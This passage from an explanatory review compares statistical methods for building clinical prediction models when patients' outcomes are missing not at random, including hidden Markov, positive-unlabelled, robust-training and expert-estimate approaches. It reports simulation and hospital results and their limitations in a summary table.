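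In simulations that followed these rules, the model's AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.743 for the best alternative, and its calibration error was 0.040, compared with 0.155. It also did well on 425,087 real emergency visits in Boston, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers averaged accuracy over two tasks, and only the new model had been trained on both. The tasks were predicting admission to intensive care and predicting death among admitted patients. Models trained only to predict death tended to rank admitted patients by risk of death more accurately than the new model did.

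The model estimated that doctors admitted women to intensive care at a 5.1% risk of death and men at 4.5%. Sadhuka and colleagues warn that crowding or unrecorded illness, rather than bias, could explain the difference. The estimate assumes that doctors admit patients according to their risk of dying, but people also enter hospital for operations, pain relief or observation. The model would wrongly count some of those admissions as evidence of a high risk of death. Sadhuka and colleagues had no real data on deaths after discharge to check the model's predictions for patients sent home.

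### Using the stage at which doctors find a disease

For diseases that steadily get worse, the stage at diagnosis contains information about testing. If doctors seldom test a group, more of its cases will be advanced when diagnosed. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship in a hidden Markov model, which describes a sequence of states that researchers observe only occasionally.

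In this model, a person may move from no disease to early disease, or from early to late disease, in each period, but never back. The chance of a test depends on characteristics such as diabetes or sex and on the current stage, which allows for MNAR because ill people can be more likely to get the test. After fitting the model, the researchers estimate who would have had a diagnosis if doctors had tested everyone as often as a well-monitored reference group. They fill in those diagnoses and train an ordinary prediction model on the result. This second model predicts diagnosis under better testing, so it will still underestimate the risk of disease if doctors miss cases in the reference group.

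The method also assumes that tests are never wrong, testing rates stay constant, early disease progresses at the same rate in everyone, and everyone with late disease is equally likely to be tested. The researchers checked some of these assumptions in simulations of 50,000 people, a fifth of whom belonged to an undertested group. For that group, the table shows the number of diagnoses expected under equal testing divided by the number the model predicted, so the ideal value is 1.

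| Simulation | Ordinary model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1.34 | 1.01 |
| Tests miss 10% of early and 5% of late cases | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| The disease progresses faster in the undertested group | not given here | 0.90 |

When tests missed some cases, the method's predictions still improved, but it estimated that 65% of early cases progressed in each period, when the true figure was 10%.

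Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues then studied 123,460 UK Biobank participants, of whom 3,524 had a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease within five years. People with diabetes had about ten times the odds of getting a urine test in any six-month period. With the correction, the ratio of observed to predicted cases among people without diabetes improved from 1.55 to 1.01. But the observed cases included those the hidden Markov model had filled in. A prediction model trained on those labels should agree with them whether or not they are correct, so the result is not independent evidence that the correction works.

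### Learning from positive results alone

Methods for positive and unlabelled data reverse the formula for labelling untested patients as negative. They divide the share of patients with a positive label by the chance that an ill patient gets the test. At hospital A, dividing 9% by 0.9 and 6% by 0.6 gives the correct risk of 10% for patients with and without F.

Those two chances are hard to know. If a developer assumed that doctors test 75% of ill patients in both groups, the estimates would be 12% and 8%, and F would still seem to raise the risk by half. Outside studies, such as the Florida research on missed strokes, can provide better figures. Without them, the developer has to infer the chances from assumptions about the shape of the data.

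These methods also ignore negative test results, which are useful when available. At hospital A they would treat the 90 patients without F who tested negative the same as the 850 who had no test. Chang and Wiens compared their own method with one of these methods, which estimates how testing depends on the features. In their main simulation, that method ranked patients less accurately than theirs, and they attribute this partly to its discarding the negative results.

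### Training for the worst case and choosing new tests

In *Model Robustness and Active Learning with Missing-Not-At-Random Outcomes*, Mishler, Ghassemi and colleagues combine robust training with active learning to handle MNAR outcomes. Robust training aims to find the model with the best worst-case performance across a set of possibilities for the missing outcomes. Active learning is used to choose which new outcomes to collect, so that a limited number of tests improves the model as much as possible.

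Robust training is more useful when the range of possible risks is narrower. The records at hospital A allow any risk from 6% to 91% without F. A developer minimizing the largest possible error would predict the midpoint, about 49%, nearly five times the true risk. If the prevalence is known to be 10%, the range narrows to 6% to 11%, and the midpoint is 8.5%.

New tests can narrow the range further. Hospital A would learn most from testing the untested patients without F, because their risk is the least certain. Mishler and colleagues tailored both the training and the choice of which new outcomes to collect to MNAR data. They report that this worked better in experiments than standard active learning, and better than collecting outcomes without choosing them in this way. In a hospital, the method would depend on staff testing the selected patients.

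### Training on experts' estimates

Some outcomes can never be recovered by a later test. In their cardiac arrest study, Shen and colleagues also used the experts' estimates to train models, fitting them to the 1,068 patients with known outcomes and penalizing them for disagreeing with the experts about the other 1,429. Some models gave extra weight to patients known to have done badly.

The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the known outcome, so lower is better. The last column is the average gap between the model's prediction and the experts' estimate.

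| Neural network | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate use of experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong use of experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

Bringing the models into agreement with the experts made their predicted probabilities much less accurate. Of the patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered, so predicting a 68% chance for each of them would give a Brier score of 0.218. Both models that used the experts' estimates had worse scores than this, although they ranked patients as well as before. The extra weight on bad outcomes probably explains part of the loss of accuracy. A different kind of model that used the experts' estimates without this weighting had a Brier score of 0.173 and an average gap of 0.164.

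A small gap also does not prove that a model's predictions are right for patients with unknown outcomes. The experts may have been too pessimistic, and a model that reproduces their judgments would have the same error. Expert review is most useful when a hospital cannot run the missing test because the test is dangerous, the patient has died or the disease has already passed.

### The methods compared

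| Method | What must be true | Data needed | Strongest evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting and Begg-Greenes | MAR; every kind of patient has some chance of a test | Features of tested and untested patients | Mathematical proof under MAR | Treats the tested as typical when doctors chose the sickest |
| Ulichney and Coston's estimator | MAR; the same risk at both hospitals for the same features; similar enough patients | Features from both hospitals, outcomes from one | Least bias at three hospitals, with simulated outcomes and missingness | Bias grows with the influence of unrecorded factors |
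| Prevalence and expertise constraints | Correct prevalence; some features affect testing only through risk | A prevalence figure for the same kind of patients | Later cancers in women who had gone without a mammogram | A wrong prevalence can exclude the true risk |
| Weights from outside data | Outside figures describe local selection | Selection rates by outcome and patient group | London results moved closer to other studies | Wide margins of error |
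| Selection model with a range of λ | The range includes the truth | Features and a plausible range for λ | Simulated missingness, with the true λ supplied | The range is too wide to settle the question |
| Chang and Wiens's method | MAR; accurate tests | Features, testing decisions and patient groups | Simulated missingness only, partly in real sepsis records | Misses suspicion that nobody recorded |
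| Model of successive decisions | Doctors apply thresholds to the risk of death | Decisions at every stage | Simulated missingness; real checks only on admitted patients | Mistakes other reasons for admission for risk |
| Hidden Markov model | The disease only gets worse; tests are accurate | Repeated tests and the stage at diagnosis | Simulated missingness; no independent check in real records | Misjudges testing and progression when tests miss cases |
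| Positive and unlabelled learning | The chance that an ill patient gets a test is known or correctly modelled | Positive results, features and often outside data | Recovers the risk exactly if that chance is correct | Mistakes infrequent testing for low risk |
| Robust training with new tests | The truth lies within the allowed possibilities; staff test the chosen patients | A budget for new tests | Experiments against standard ways of collecting outcomes | Overcautious predictions or skipped tests |
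| Expert judgement | Experts' estimates are close to the truth | Several reviews of each patient | Agreement with experts on 1,429 real patients | Copies experts' mistakes |
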